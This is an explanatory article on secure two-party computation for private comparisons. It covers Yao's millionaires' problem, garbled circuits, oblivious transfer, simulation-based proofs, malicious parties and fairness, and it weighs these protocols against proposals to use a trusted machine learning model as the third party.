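# Secure two-party computation and trust in a learned model for private comparisons

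## What is a private comparison, and whom must the parties trust?

A private comparison lets two people learn how their confidential data compare without showing the data to each other. Cryptographers do this with secure two-party computation, a type of protocol in which two parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond its output. The protocol is a fixed schedule of calculations and messages, and its designers prove, from stated mathematical assumptions, that it keeps the inputs private. Since 2025, some researchers have proposed that the parties instead give both inputs to a machine learning model that they trust to return only the agreed answer.

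The founding example dates from 1982, when the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, described two millionaires who "wish to know who is richer" but do not want to find out anything else about each other's wealth. Cryptographers call the two of them Alice and Bob. Alice holds a number x, Bob holds a number y, and the function they want to compute is

f(x, y) = 1 if x > y, and 0 otherwise.

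The output is a single bit. It is 0 both when Alice is poorer and when the two fortunes are equal, so she cannot tell these cases apart. Yao treated this "millionaires' problem" as one case of a much more general problem, in which any number of people each hold a whole number from a limited range and want to compute some function of all the numbers.

In *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018) call the millionaires' problem a toy, useful only for illustration. Bargaining raises much the same problem in practice. A seller has a lowest acceptable price and a buyer has a highest one, and a sale is possible if the buyer's figure is at least as high as the seller's, but neither wants to name a figure first. Yao listed the sale of a house among the applications. Danish sugar-beet farmers had a similar worry when they bid for production contracts,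 because their bids revealed their costs and only one company in the country, Danisco, processed beets. Researchers built an auction in which Danisco, the farmers' association and the research team jointly computed the result without exposing the bids. By Evans and colleagues' account, this three-party computation is widely considered the first commercial use of secure multi-party computation.

### The trusted third party as the standard

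Alice and Bob can easily make a private comparison if they have a friend they both trust. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, the security writer Bruce Schneier gives the example of two people who each whisper their income to such a friend, who then announces whose is greater. But the friend now knows both incomes, and Alice and Bob must rely on the friend's character for protection.

Cryptographers judge real protocols against an imaginary trusted third party, which receives both inputs, returns only the agreed answer and does nothing else. Evans and colleagues call this setting the "ideal world". They prefer it to a list of every harm a protocol should prevent, because nobody could say when the list was complete. It is easy to see what an attacker can do in the ideal world, where they may control Alice or Bob but never the third party. They can choose what that person submits and see the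 answer. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve nothing against it beyond what they could achieve in the ideal world.

A model that took over the friend's job would have to do what the friend does, so the same benchmark applies to it. Three separate requirements follow from that benchmark.

The answer must be correct and the same for both parties. If Alice has more than Bob, both must be told that Alice has more.

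The inputs must stay private, apart from what the answer itself implies, which can be a lot. In Yao's version of the problem, suppose both fortunes are whole numbers of millions from 1 to 10. If Alice has 4 million and learns that she is the richer, she knows that Bob has 1, 2 or 3 million. If she had 2 million, she would learn from the same answer that Bob has exactly 1 million. No method of computing the answer can prevent these inferences, but Yao's definition of privacy requires that she learn nothing more. Let G be the set of values of Bob's fortune, y, that fit both her own number and the answer. If all combinations of fortunes were equally likely at the start, Alice must end up assigning each value in G the probability 1/|G|, up to a small error. When she has 4 million, that probability is one third. The requirement must also hold, except with a small probability, if she keeps calculating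 for any reasonable length of time afterwards.

Finally, neither party may change the agreed function. Suppose Bob could get the friend to announce "Alice" if Alice's fortune is an odd number of millions and "Bob" if it is even. The announcement would look legitimate, but it would give Bob a fact about x that the agreed comparison could not have revealed, whatever number he had whispered. Such tampering is difficult when the function only compares two numbers and both parties can inspect the rule. It is easier when the function is a question in ordinary English, because a small change of wording can change what the answer reveals.

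A method can meet one of these demands and fail another. A friend who always says "Alice" keeps both numbers secret but is wrong whenever Bob is richer. If the friend instead reads both numbers aloud before naming the richer person, the answer is right but neither number stays private. So evidence that a model compares numbers accurately is not evidence that it keeps them private, or vice versa.

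Even a protocol that meets all three demands cannot stop Bob from whispering a false figure. Yao accepted from the start that a protocol can never prevent a party from acting as if it held a different number, and can at most ensure that no other form of cheating succeeds. Schneier's example avoids this problem by assuming that both people want the true answer and so have no reason to lie.

### Two kinds of untrustworthy party

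How hard it is to match the third party depends on how badly Alice or Bob might behave. Cryptographers mostly work with two assumptions about this, and Yao's paper contains an example of each.

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the messages it receives. In Yao's example, Bob follows every step correctly, then does extra calculations on those messages, without Alice noticing, to try to find out whether she has at least 9 million. With a trusted third party, Bob would see only the answer, so a good protocol must not let him learn more than he could from the answer alone.

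Evans and colleagues concede that this kind of attacker may seem weak, but they point out that protecting against it is far from trivial and that protocols with this protection often serve as the basis for stronger ones. This kind of attacker also fits a common situation: two companies may trust each other to run the agreed software faithfully today, but neither can promise that no intruder will copy its stored records next year.

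A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. In Yao's first solution to the millionaires' problem, Bob works out the result and reports it to Alice in the last step. A malicious Bob can report the wrong result, so that he learns who is richer and Alice is deceived. He could do less harm if they both told a friend their figures and the friend announced the answer. A false figure from Bob might make the answer wrong, but both of them would hear the same answer, and Bob would be as ignorant of the truth as Alice.

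Both definitions carry over to models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that runs a language model on the data of several parties. It allows for both malicious participants and "honest-but-curious" ones, a common synonym for semi-honest, who follow the rules but try to infer more than they should. A malicious participant can send malformed messages, as in any protocol, and can also ask the model questions designed to draw out someone else's data. This second attack isn't possible in a protocol for comparing two numbers, because the only input it takes from each party is a number.

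### A protocol or a model in the third party's place

A language model is a program that produces text using a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for it to follow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A user then gives the finished model a prompt, which contains instructions and any material they apply to. The prompt takes up part of the context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines this as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. Anthropic likens it to working memory, as distinct from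 the large body of text used in training. In a private comparison, the context window would contain both Alice's and Bob's data in readable form, and the weights would ordinarily remain unchanged.

A trusted execution environment is a secure area inside a processor that runs code and handles information in isolation from the rest of the system, according to *Trusted execution environments*, guidance from the UK data protection regulator (the ICO). Such hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running, so people elsewhere can check the program before sending it anything.

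Secure two-party computation removes the need for a third party. Alice and Bob exchange messages under a protocol such as Yao's, and only the owner of each number ever holds it in readable form. Instead of trusting a friend, they must trust some mathematics. Yao's protocol relies on the existence of functions that are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.

The other method keeps the third party but uses a learned model in that role. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), all at Google or Google DeepMind, propose that a capable model receive both inputs inside a closed environment that restricts what may go in and come out and keeps nothing afterwards. Like cryptographers, they aim for correctness and privacy, but they acknowledge that their guarantees rest on heuristic assumptions about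 the model and its environment, whereas a cryptographic protocol has a proof. They also concede that in a sense they have only exchanged one trusted third party for another. They argue that the new arrangement requires less trust, because Alice and Bob would rely on the model's design and on limits to what it can store and release instead of on somebody's honesty.

Schneier adds that the parties could take the model into their own laboratory beforehand, test it as often as they liked and delete it afterwards, none of which is possible with a friend. A reader who commented on Schneier's article asked how anyone would know that the model had been deleted. The same question applies to the rest of the environment. If the parties rely on a trusted execution environment for that assurance, Alice and Bob must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He make that assumption explicitly. Their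 parties distrust each other, the server's operator and all software outside the protected area, but they accept any attestation signed by a maker such as Intel or Nvidia.

The millionaires themselves seem to have little reason to trust a learned model. Shumailov and colleagues use the millionaires' problem to introduce their idea but later call it an unlikely application, because two-party computation solves it relatively easily. Another of Schneier's commenters objected that even people who want a machine as their third party don't need a language model here. They could agree on a trivial program that takes two incomes, prints the result of the comparison and deletes both figures.

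The case for a model begins with questions that are hard to reduce to an exact rule, such as Schneier's example, "Which of these two business plans is a riskier investment?" A general-purpose cryptographic protocol needs its function written as a circuit, a fixed network of elementary logical operations on bits. The rule for x > y is easy to write this way. But nobody has written such a rule for the riskiness of a business plan, which may depend on a vague sentence about suppliers or a competitor the plan fails to mention. Duddu and He describe a smaller case of the same difficulty, in which two parties each hold a confidential list of suspicious bank accounts. One list includes a shell company that routes funds, and the other includes a front business with pass-through transfers. A protocol that looks for identical entries finds none, although a person who read both lists would see at once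 that they share a pattern.

Alice and Bob could agree on a formula for risk, such as debt divided by expected revenue. Each would then calculate one number, which would reduce their comparison to the millionaires' problem, with its proofs. But they would get an exact answer to a narrower question than the one they wanted to ask. If they ask a model the original question instead, they have no exact definition of a right answer. Shumailov and colleagues regard this as partly unavoidable, since ordinary language is often too imprecise to map onto a mathematical function. The human third party would have the same problem. Two honest and competent investors who read both plans might well disagree about which is riskier, so the answer would depend on which investor Alice and Bob asked.

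## How does secure two-party computation compare two numbers, and what does its proof say?

Yao's 1982 paper gives a complete protocol for two millionaires, Alice with x million and Bob with y million, where x and y are between 1 and 10. It needs a function E that Alice has published, which anyone can compute but only she can reverse.

1. Bob picks a large random number r, computes k = E(r) and sends Alice the number k − y + 1.
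2. Alice takes ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent, and reverses E on each of them. The y-th number in the row is k, so the y-th result is r. Alice doesn't know y, so she can't tell which result that is.
3. Alice picks a random prime p and replaces each result with its remainder after division by p. If any two remainders differ by less than 2, she tries another prime.
4. She leaves the first x remainders as they are, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the list along with p.
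5. Bob looks at the y-th entry. If it equals the remainder of r, Alice left it alone, so x is at least y. Otherwise y is greater than x. He tells Alice the result.

Bob knows the correct value of only one of the ten entries, so he can't tell which of the others Alice has raised. Alice sends only the remainders after division by p because, if she sent the full results, Bob could apply E to each one and check whether he got back the number that belongs in that place in the row. Far too many numbers share each remainder for him to try them all.

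Alice's list has one entry for every possible fortune, so if the fortunes were 32-bit numbers, she would have to send about 4.3 billion entries. At 16 bytes each, that is 69 gigabytes, and each extra bit in the fortunes would double it. Yao pointed out that the protocol becomes impractical for large ranges, and in the same paper he announced that any function a Boolean circuit can compute has a private protocol whose communication grows only in proportion to the size of the circuit. Comparing two numbers takes a small circuit, so it needs little communication. But Yao also proved that for a randomly chosen yes-or-no function of two n-bit numbers, any private protocol must send more than 2^(n/2) bits once n is large, although n bits would be enough without privacy.

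Cryptographers now use a garbled circuit for this comparison. The 1982 paper does not describe that construction, which Yao presented in a talk a few years later. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) believed that their paper, *A Proof of Security of Yao’s Protocol for Two-Party Computation*, was the first to publish a full proof of its security.

### A circuit for comparing numbers

A comparison needs only two kinds of gate. An AND gate (∧) outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an XOR gate (⊕) outputs 1 if its inputs differ. Kolesnikov, Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Improved Garbled Circuit Building Blocks and Applications to Auctions and Computing Minima*, describe a circuit that works through the two numbers from the lowest bit to the highest. It carries along one bit, c, which starts at 0. At position i, where Alice's bit is xᵢ and Bob's is yᵢ, the new value is

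cᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ ⊕ ((xᵢ ⊕ cᵢ) ∧ (yᵢ ⊕ cᵢ)).

If the two bits are equal, both inputs to the AND gate equal xᵢ ⊕ cᵢ, and the formula reduces to cᵢ, so c doesn't change. If the bits differ, the inputs to the AND gate are opposites, so the gate outputs 0 and c becomes Alice's bit, xᵢ. After the last step, c holds Alice's bit from the highest position at which the numbers differ. That bit is 1 exactly when x > y.

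Suppose x = 3 and y = 2, which are 11 and 10 in binary. Their lowest bits are 1 and 0, and their next bits are both 1.

- c₁ = 0
- c₂ = 1 ⊕ ((1 ⊕ 0) ∧ (0 ⊕ 0)) = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1
- c₃ = 1 ⊕ ((1 ⊕ 1) ∧ (1 ⊕ 1)) = 1 ⊕ 0 = 1

The final value is 1, so Alice has more. Each position uses three XOR gates and one AND gate. Only the AND gates require much computation or communication.

### Garbling the circuit

Anyone who ran this circuit unencrypted would see both numbers. Alice therefore prepares a garbled circuit, an encrypted form that Bob can run once without learning the values on its wires. For each wire, she picks two random strings, called labels, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. Bob ends up with exactly one label for each wire, and because both are random, he can't tell which bit his label stands for.

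Alice gives Bob an encrypted table for each gate, which lets him use the labels that enter the gate to find the label that leaves it. Suppose an AND gate has input wires a and b and output wire g. A₀ and A₁ are the labels for 0 and 1 on wire a, and B₀, B₁, G₀ and G₁ are the corresponding labels on wires b and g. Each row of the table contains an output label that Alice has encrypted twice, using one label from each input wire as a key.

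| a | b | g | Row that Alice encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | G₀ under A₀ and B₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | G₀ under A₀ and B₁ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | G₀ under A₁ and B₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | G₁ under A₁ and B₁ |

Alice sends only the encrypted entries, in random order. If Bob holds A₁ and B₀, he can decrypt one of them to get G₀. Every other entry needs at least one label he doesn't have. In Lindell and Pinkas's version, Alice appends a string of zeros to each label before encrypting it, so Bob can try the entries in turn until one decrypts to something that ends in zeros. In later versions, each label has a random pointer bit, and Bob uses the two pointer bits to find the right entry immediately.

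*Improved Garbled Circuit* (Kolesnikov and Schneider, 2008) introduced a way for Alice to choose her labels so that XOR gates need no table. She picks one secret random string Δ for the whole circuit and makes the two labels on every wire differ by Δ. If A stands for 0 on wire a, then A ⊕ Δ stands for 1. (Applied to strings, ⊕ works bit by bit.) To evaluate an XOR gate, Bob XORs the two labels he holds. If both contain Δ, the two copies cancel and he gets the label for 0. If only one contains it, he gets the label for 1.

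The table below shows Bob's steps in the example, where x = 3 and y = 2. A plain letter is the label for 0 on that wire. The middle column is for the reader. Bob sees only the strings on the right and doesn't know which contain Δ.

| Wire | Hidden value | Label Bob holds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | X₁ ⊕ Δ |
| y₁ | 0 | Y₁ |
| g₁ = x₁ ∧ y₁ | 0 | G₁, from the first encrypted table |
| c₂ = x₁ ⊕ g₁ | 1 | C₂ ⊕ Δ, where C₂ = X₁ ⊕ G₁ |
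| x₂ ⊕ c₂ | 0 | X₂ ⊕ C₂ |
| y₂ ⊕ c₂ | 0 | Y₂ ⊕ C₂ |
| g₂, the second AND gate | 0 | G₂, from the second encrypted table |
| c₃ = x₂ ⊕ g₂ | 1 | C₃ ⊕ Δ, where C₃ = X₂ ⊕ G₂ |

Bob needs to know which bit the last label stands for. Alice can't send him both output labels, because he could XOR them to get Δ, which would let him decrypt the whole circuit. Instead, she can send a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that is hard to reverse) of each label, one marked 0 and the other 1. Bob hashes his label, finds that the result matches the hash marked 1, and tells Alice that she has more.

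### How Bob gets his own labels

Bob needs one label for each input bit before he can run the circuit. Alice sends him the labels for her own bits, which look random to him. Bob's bits are harder to handle. If Alice sent both labels for each bit, he could run the circuit on any y, and with 32-bit numbers he could find x exactly in 32 well-chosen runs. But if he told her which labels he wanted, she would learn y.

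They solve this with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which. Lindell and Pinkas describe a version for one-bit messages. Alice publishes a function F that only she can reverse. Bob picks a random number v and computes F(v). He also picks a second number directly, without knowing which input to F produces it. He sends Alice both numbers, putting F(v) first if he wants the first message and second if he wants the second.

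Alice reverses F on both numbers. From each result she calculates one bit that nobody could predict without reversing F, XORs it with the corresponding message, and sends Bob the two masked messages. Bob knows v, so he can remove the mask from the message he chose, but not from the other. Alice has seen two random-looking numbers and can't tell which one he made from v. They can repeat this for each bit of a label. The method is secure only if Bob is semi-honest, because a malicious Bob could make both numbers from starting points he knows and read both messages.

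Faster versions transfer whole labels. In oblivious transfer extension, the parties perform a fixed number of computationally intensive transfers, such as 128, and use fast hashing to turn them into as many as they need.

### What a comparison costs

Alice's encrypted tables have four entries per AND gate in the classical construction. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, reduced this to two while keeping XOR gates free. Their method, half-gates garbling, uses the identity

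a ∧ b = (a ∧ r) ⊕ (a ∧ (r ⊕ b)),

where r is a random bit that Alice chooses. She knows r, so for the first half she only has to garble a gate that always outputs 0 (if r = 0) or copies a (if r = 1). That takes two entries instead of four. Bob learns r ⊕ b, which is safe because r is random, and since he then knows one input to the second half, two entries are enough there as well. In each half, Alice chooses the output label so that one of the two entries consists entirely of zeros and she needn't send it. One entry per half remains. With 128-bit labels, an AND gate therefore costs 256 bits, or 32 bytes.

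A 32-bit comparison has 32 AND gates, so its garbled tables take 1,024 bytes. The labels for Alice's bits add 512 bytes. Oblivious transfer requires sending more data than either. Kolesnikov and colleagues give formulas for a version in which the parties do most of the work beforehand on random values. The following estimate combines those formulas with half-gates garbling.

| What Alice and Bob send for a 32-bit comparison | Approximate size |
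|---|---|
| Garbled tables for 32 AND gates | 1,024 bytes |
| Labels for Alice's 32 bits | 512 bytes |
| Oblivious transfers, preparation | 6,144 bytes |
| Oblivious transfers, final exchange | 1,024 bytes |
| Total | 8,704 bytes |

Everything except Alice's labels and the final exchange can happen before either party knows which numbers they will compare, leaving only about 1.5 kilobytes to send afterward. Another oblivious transfer protocol that Kolesnikov and colleagues mention would roughly halve the data sent in the transfers, but its proof relies on treating a hash function as perfectly random. For 16-bit numbers, their 2009 protocol needed 4.8 kilobytes at the 128-bit security level. Earlier protocols based on homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, needed between 12 and 246 kilobytes.

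Evaluating the gates takes very little time. By 2013, software using an ordinary processor's encryption instructions could evaluate a garbled gate in about 23 clock cycles on average. A 32-bit comparison has 128 gates, including the XOR gates, so at that rate it would take about 3,000 cycles, or one microsecond at 3 gigahertz. Setting up the oblivious transfers takes longer, and so does waiting for messages, which take tens of milliseconds to cross an ocean.

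Zahur and colleagues proved that any scheme of the type then in use, which combines garbled entries and labels by fixed linear rules, needs at least two entries per AND gate. Rosulek and Roy later got below this limit in *Three Halves Make a Whole?* by splitting each label in half and letting randomly chosen control bits determine how Bob calculates each half. Their scheme needs 1.5 times the label length plus 5 bits for each AND gate, or 197 bits with 128-bit labels. This reduces the garbled tables for the 32-bit comparison from 1,024 bytes to 788 but requires up to 50% more hashing.

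The smallest garbled circuits now use encryption based on lattice problems. In *BitGC* (2025), Liu, Wang, Yang and Yu reduced the communication to one bit per gate, plus an encrypted random seed that Alice sends and Bob expands into most of what he needs. In *BitGC Made (More) Efficient*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made XOR gates need no communication again and used 5 bits per AND gate in their fastest version. They garbled a circuit for AES-128, a standard encryption algorithm, in 2 minutes on one processor core, and the result took up 4 kilobytes. With half gates, a commonly used AES-128 circuit, which has 6,400 AND gates, would take up about 205 kilobytes but could be garbled in a few milliseconds. The older method is clearly better for two millionaires, because the newer one would save them less than a kilobyte on the gates and require them to send the seed as well. The newer method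 could be better for a very large circuit, such as one for a whole language model, on a slow connection.

### What the proof establishes

None of this shows that Bob learns only the answer. He receives a lot of material that depends on x, including labels for all of Alice's bits, and saying that this material looks random isn't enough. A simulation proof shows that whatever a party sees in a protocol could be generated from that party's input and output alone.

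Lindell and Pinkas define Bob's view as everything he has at the end, which is his input, his random choices and the messages he received:

view₂(x, y) = (y, r, m₁, …, mₜ).

Alice's view, view₁(x, y), has the same form with her input x. A protocol for a function like comparison, which has no randomness of its own, is private against semi-honest parties if there are two efficient algorithms, S₁ and S₂, called simulators, such that for all x and y of the same length

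S₁(x, f(x, y)) ≈ view₁(x, y)

S₂(y, f(x, y)) ≈ view₂(x, y).

The protocol must also give the right answer, except with a tiny probability. The sign ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart. More exactly, let D be any efficient algorithm that reads a view and outputs 0 or 1. Then for every polynomial p,

|Pr[D(S₂(y, f(x, y))) = 1] − Pr[D(view₂(x, y)) = 1]| < 1/p(n)

once n is large enough, and the same holds for S₁ and Alice's view. Here n is the security parameter, the number that sets how hard the protocol is to break. In a garbled circuit it is the length of the labels.

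Suppose Bob had a trick for working out Alice's number, x, from the messages. He could try the same trick on the output of S₂. S₂ receives only y and the answer, so the trick couldn't reveal anything about x there beyond what Bob could already deduce from those two. If it revealed more on real messages, Bob could use it to tell them apart from simulated ones, which the definition rules out. So no such trick can exist, including any that nobody has thought of yet. This is the main advantage of a simulation proof over a list of failed attacks.

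Lindell and Pinkas prove that Yao's protocol satisfies the definition by constructing the two simulators. Alice's is easier because she sees only her side of the oblivious transfers and Bob's final message with the answer. Her simulator, S₁, garbles a circuit just as Alice would, uses the existing simulator for oblivious transfer to generate her side of each transfer, and adds the answer, which it is given. To show that the result looks like a real view, Lindell and Pinkas replace the real transfers with simulated ones one at a time. If an algorithm could distinguish the first version from the last, it could also distinguish some two consecutive versions, and it could then be used to break oblivious transfer.

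Bob's simulator, S₂, is harder to construct because it must produce a garbled circuit and labels for Alice's bits without knowing those bits. S₂ makes a fake circuit in which all four entries of each gate contain the same output label. The circuit therefore gives the same result whatever labels go into it, so S₂ can supply either label for each of Alice's bits. S₂ then writes the decoding table so that this result decodes to the correct answer, f(x, y).

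The main step of the proof is to show that Bob can't distinguish this fake from a real garbled circuit. He can decrypt only one entry in each gate, and in both circuits that entry gives him a random-looking label. The circuits differ in the other three entries, but Alice has encrypted each of those under at least one label that he doesn't hold. Lindell and Pinkas again make the change gradually, replacing the gates of a real circuit with fake ones one at a time, and show that anyone who noticed a single replacement could break the encryption.

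The theorem applies to the classical construction, in which all the labels are independent and each gate has four entries. The more efficient schemes need their own proofs. Free XOR makes every pair of labels differ by the same Δ, so its proof assumes that the hash function is circular correlation robust, meaning that its outputs look random even when its inputs depend on Δ and its outputs are XORed with strings that also depend on Δ. According to Acharya, Azari and colleagues, in *Securely Instantiating ‘Half Gates’ Garbling in the Standard Model*, the security of half gates had rested on assumptions that cryptographers knew how to satisfy only in idealized models. Many programs used a fast hash function built from AES with a fixed key, and researchers later found an attack on these programs that needs about 2ⁿ/C steps for n-bit labels and C AND gates. With 128-bit labels and 32 AND gates,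 the attack still needs about 2¹²³ steps, so it doesn't threaten a single comparison, but garbling billions of gates leaves a smaller security margin than the label length suggests.

The theorem guarantees that an attacker's advantage becomes negligible as the number of bits, n, grows, but it gives no specific value for n, so people who build systems have to decide how large is enough. Searching all 2¹²⁸ possible labels at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years. But if somebody finds a much better method than guessing, they could apply it to messages that an intruder copied years before.

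### Why the proof needs an assumption

Lindell and Pinkas's theorem assumes that the encryption and the oblivious transfer are secure, which in turn depends on some calculation being hard. If Alice and Bob have only the messages they send each other to work with, no protocol can compare their numbers and keep both private from somebody with unlimited computing power, even when each number is a single bit.

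Let x and y each be 0 or 1, so that f(x, y) = 1 only if x = 1 and y = 0. Let T be a complete record of the messages in one run. Each message depends only on the sender's number, the sender's random choices and the messages before it. The probability of a given record is therefore a product of two factors, one for each party:

Pr[T | x, y] = a(x, T) · b(y, T).

If Bob has 1, the answer is 0 whatever Alice has. Bob isn't allowed to learn x, so each record must be equally likely for both values of x, which means that a(0, T) = a(1, T) for any record that can occur when Bob has 1. Similarly, if Alice has 0, the answer is 0 whatever Bob has, so b(0, T) = b(1, T) for any record that can occur when Alice has 0. Both equations hold for any record that can occur when Alice has 0 and Bob has 1, so each such record has the same probability under all four combinations of x and y. The probabilities of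 these records add up to 1 when Alice has 0 and Bob has 1, so they also add up to 1 for the other three combinations.

But if Alice has 1, she should learn whether Bob has 0 or 1, because the answer depends on it. She can't learn this from records that are equally likely either way, so a protocol with perfect privacy can't give the right answer. The same is true for larger numbers, since Alice and Bob could use any protocol that compares larger numbers to compare single bits.

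Benny Chor and Eyal Kushilevitz showed around 1990 that the only yes-or-no functions two parties can compute with this kind of privacy have the form g(x) ⊕ h(y). These functions leave nothing to hide, because each party can work out the other's contribution from the answer.

A hardness assumption removes the contradiction because the records no longer have to be equally likely, only to look alike to anyone with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited power could decrypt all the entries in Bob's garbled circuit and read off x. Nobody has proved that any function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. The parties can avoid the assumption if they have something more than messages, such as a dealer who gives them matching random strings in advance, but then they have to trust the dealer.

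### Protection against malicious parties

So far we have assumed that Alice garbles the circuit they agreed on, but she could instead garble one that outputs the lowest bit of Bob's number. Bob would get a valid-looking answer and report it to her without ever knowing she had switched circuits. In the proof, S₂ works because Bob can't tell a fake circuit from a real one, and he can't tell a dishonest circuit from an honest one for much the same reason.

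Alice could also send a useless label in one of the oblivious transfers, for example in place of the label that stands for 1 on Bob's highest bit. If Bob complains that the circuit doesn't work, she knows that his bit was 1. Bob has fewer ways to cheat. He could misreport the answer, but Alice can prevent that by asking for the output label, because he has only one of the two and can't work out the other.

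One general remedy is for each party to attach a zero-knowledge proof to every message, which proves that the sender has followed the protocol and reveals nothing else. Lindell and Pinkas thought this impractical in 2007, and in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation* they used a method called cut-and-choose instead. Alice garbles many copies of the circuit. Bob picks some of them at random, and she must reveal all the labels in those copies so that he can check them. If all of them are garbled correctly, he evaluates the rest and takes the majority answer.

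Suppose Alice sends 41 copies and Bob opens 20. To change the majority among the remaining 21, she needs at least 11 bad copies, and he must open none of them. The probability of this is C(30, 20)/C(41, 20), or about 1 in 9,000, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. More copies would make it smaller. If the copies disagree, Bob takes the majority instead of stopping. Alice could design a bad copy that disagrees only for certain values of y, so his stopping would give her information about y. The parties also need to check that Alice uses the same x in every copy and that her labels in the oblivious transfers are genuine. With 41 copies, the kilobyte of garbled tables becomes 41 kilobytes. A 41-fold increase is tolerable for a comparison but a serious burden for a large circuit.

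Authenticated garbling, which Wang, Ranellucci and Katz introduced in 2017, needs only one copy of the garbled circuit. Alice and Bob prepare it together, so that neither knows which entry in a table corresponds to which bits. Each holds half of that information, with a code attached that lets the other detect any change. Alice can still spoil an entry, but she doesn't know which values would lead Bob to open it, so she learns nothing about his number if he opens it and stops. Wang and colleagues measured 37 milliseconds for an AES computation over a local network, of which only 1 millisecond came after the parties had supplied their inputs. An AES circuit has 200 times as many AND gates as a 32-bit comparison, so protection against malicious parties is practical for comparisons. *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines authentication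 with the very small lattice-based circuits.

Alice can still use a false number, as she could with a trusted third party.

### Can both parties be sure of getting the answer?

In the protocol above, Bob learns the answer first. If he then disconnects, Alice gets nothing. In the ideal world, the friend who served as the trusted third party would have told them both, so Bob has gained an advantage he couldn't have had there. Most protocols designed to withstand malicious parties allow this. Their proofs use a weaker ideal world, in which a dishonest party may see the answer and then decide whether the other party receives it.

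Yao proved in 1982 that in any protocol for exchanging two secrets in his model, one party can, with probability at least one half, get the other's secret without giving up its own. Richard Cleve proved a more general result in 1986. Suppose two parties want to toss a coin by exchanging messages, and each must end up with a result even if the other quits. Cleve showed that in any protocol with r rounds, one party can bias the result by quitting at the right moment when the toss is going against it. This bias shrinks no faster than 1/r, so it is never negligible in a protocol of practical length.

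Cleve's result rules out complete fairness for some functions. If Alice and Bob could compute x ⊕ y fairly, they could toss a fair coin by each choosing a random bit. In 2008, Gordon, Hazay, Katz and Lindell showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, including the one in the millionaires' problem. For two decades, many cryptographers had taken Cleve's result to mean that hardly any such functions existed.

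In the protocol, Alice holds a number x and Bob holds a number y, both from 1 to m. They first use an ordinary secure computation to split the answer into encrypted pieces, which are useless on their own. They then exchange pieces over m rounds, so that Alice learns the answer in round x and Bob learns it in round y, with Alice going first if these are the same round. In every other round, each gets only a blank. If one of them quits before the other has the answer, the other assumes that the quitter had the lowest possible number, 1, and works out the answer from that.

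Suppose Alice has 3, Bob has 2 and Bob quits as soon as he learns the answer in round 2. Alice doesn't have the answer yet, so she assumes that he has 1 and concludes that she has more, which is true. Her conclusion is always right in this situation because Bob can learn the answer before her only if his number is smaller. If Alice quits with the answer while Bob still has none, her number is no greater than his. Bob assumes that she has 1 and concludes that she doesn't have more, which is also true. If someone quits before learning the answer, the effect is the same as if they had given a trusted third party a number that depends on the round in which they quit. For example, if Alice has 5 and quits in round 4 instead of sending Bob his piece, he gets the answer he would have got if she had submitted 4.

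Cleve's result doesn't apply because a comparison can't be used to compute an XOR. Computing an XOR would require two possible numbers for Alice, x and x′, and two for Bob, y and y′, such that x > y and x′ > y′ but x ≤ y′ and x′ ≤ y. These inequalities imply x > y ≥ x′ > y′ ≥ x, which is impossible.

The protocol needs a round for every possible number. Comparing fortunes of 1 to 10 million, in whole millions, takes only ten rounds, but 32-bit numbers would need 4.3 billion, as many as the entries in Yao's first protocol. For numbers of that size, Alice and Bob would normally use a garbled circuit and accept that one of them could learn the answer and quit before the other learns it.

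## What does two-party computation leave unprotected?

The security proof for a garbled circuit covers the messages that Alice and Bob exchange in one run. It doesn't guarantee that their numbers are true or limit what they can learn from further runs. It also assumes that their software follows the protocol exactly and that certain calculations are hard. Anyone who wants to replace the protocol with a model should compare the model with this guarantee, not with perfect secrecy.

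### False inputs

Suppose Bob has 5 million but enters 8 million. He still learns only one bit, whether Alice has more than 8 million, but he may not find out who is richer. If Alice has 6 million, she gets a false answer. Bob gains nothing by lying if he only wants to know who has more. But a buyer who would pay up to 500,000 for a house has a reason to enter 450,000 if the price depends on his figure.

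A well-chosen rule can remove some of these incentives. If the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay. But for sales between one buyer and one seller, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, any rule that makes honesty worthwhile, forces nobody into a bad deal and needs no outside money will sometimes block a sale that would have benefited both.

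Alternatively, somebody who knows the number can vouch for it. Alice's bank could combine her balance with a random string, hash the result and sign the hash. Alice passes the signed hash to Bob, who checks the signature. She then enters the balance and the random string into the circuit, which outputs an error unless they hash to the signed value. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, this check adds about 22,800 AND gates to the 32 needed for the comparison, so the garbled tables grow from 1 kilobyte to about 730 kilobytes. The protocol must also protect against malicious parties, because otherwise Alice, who garbles the circuit, could leave out the check.

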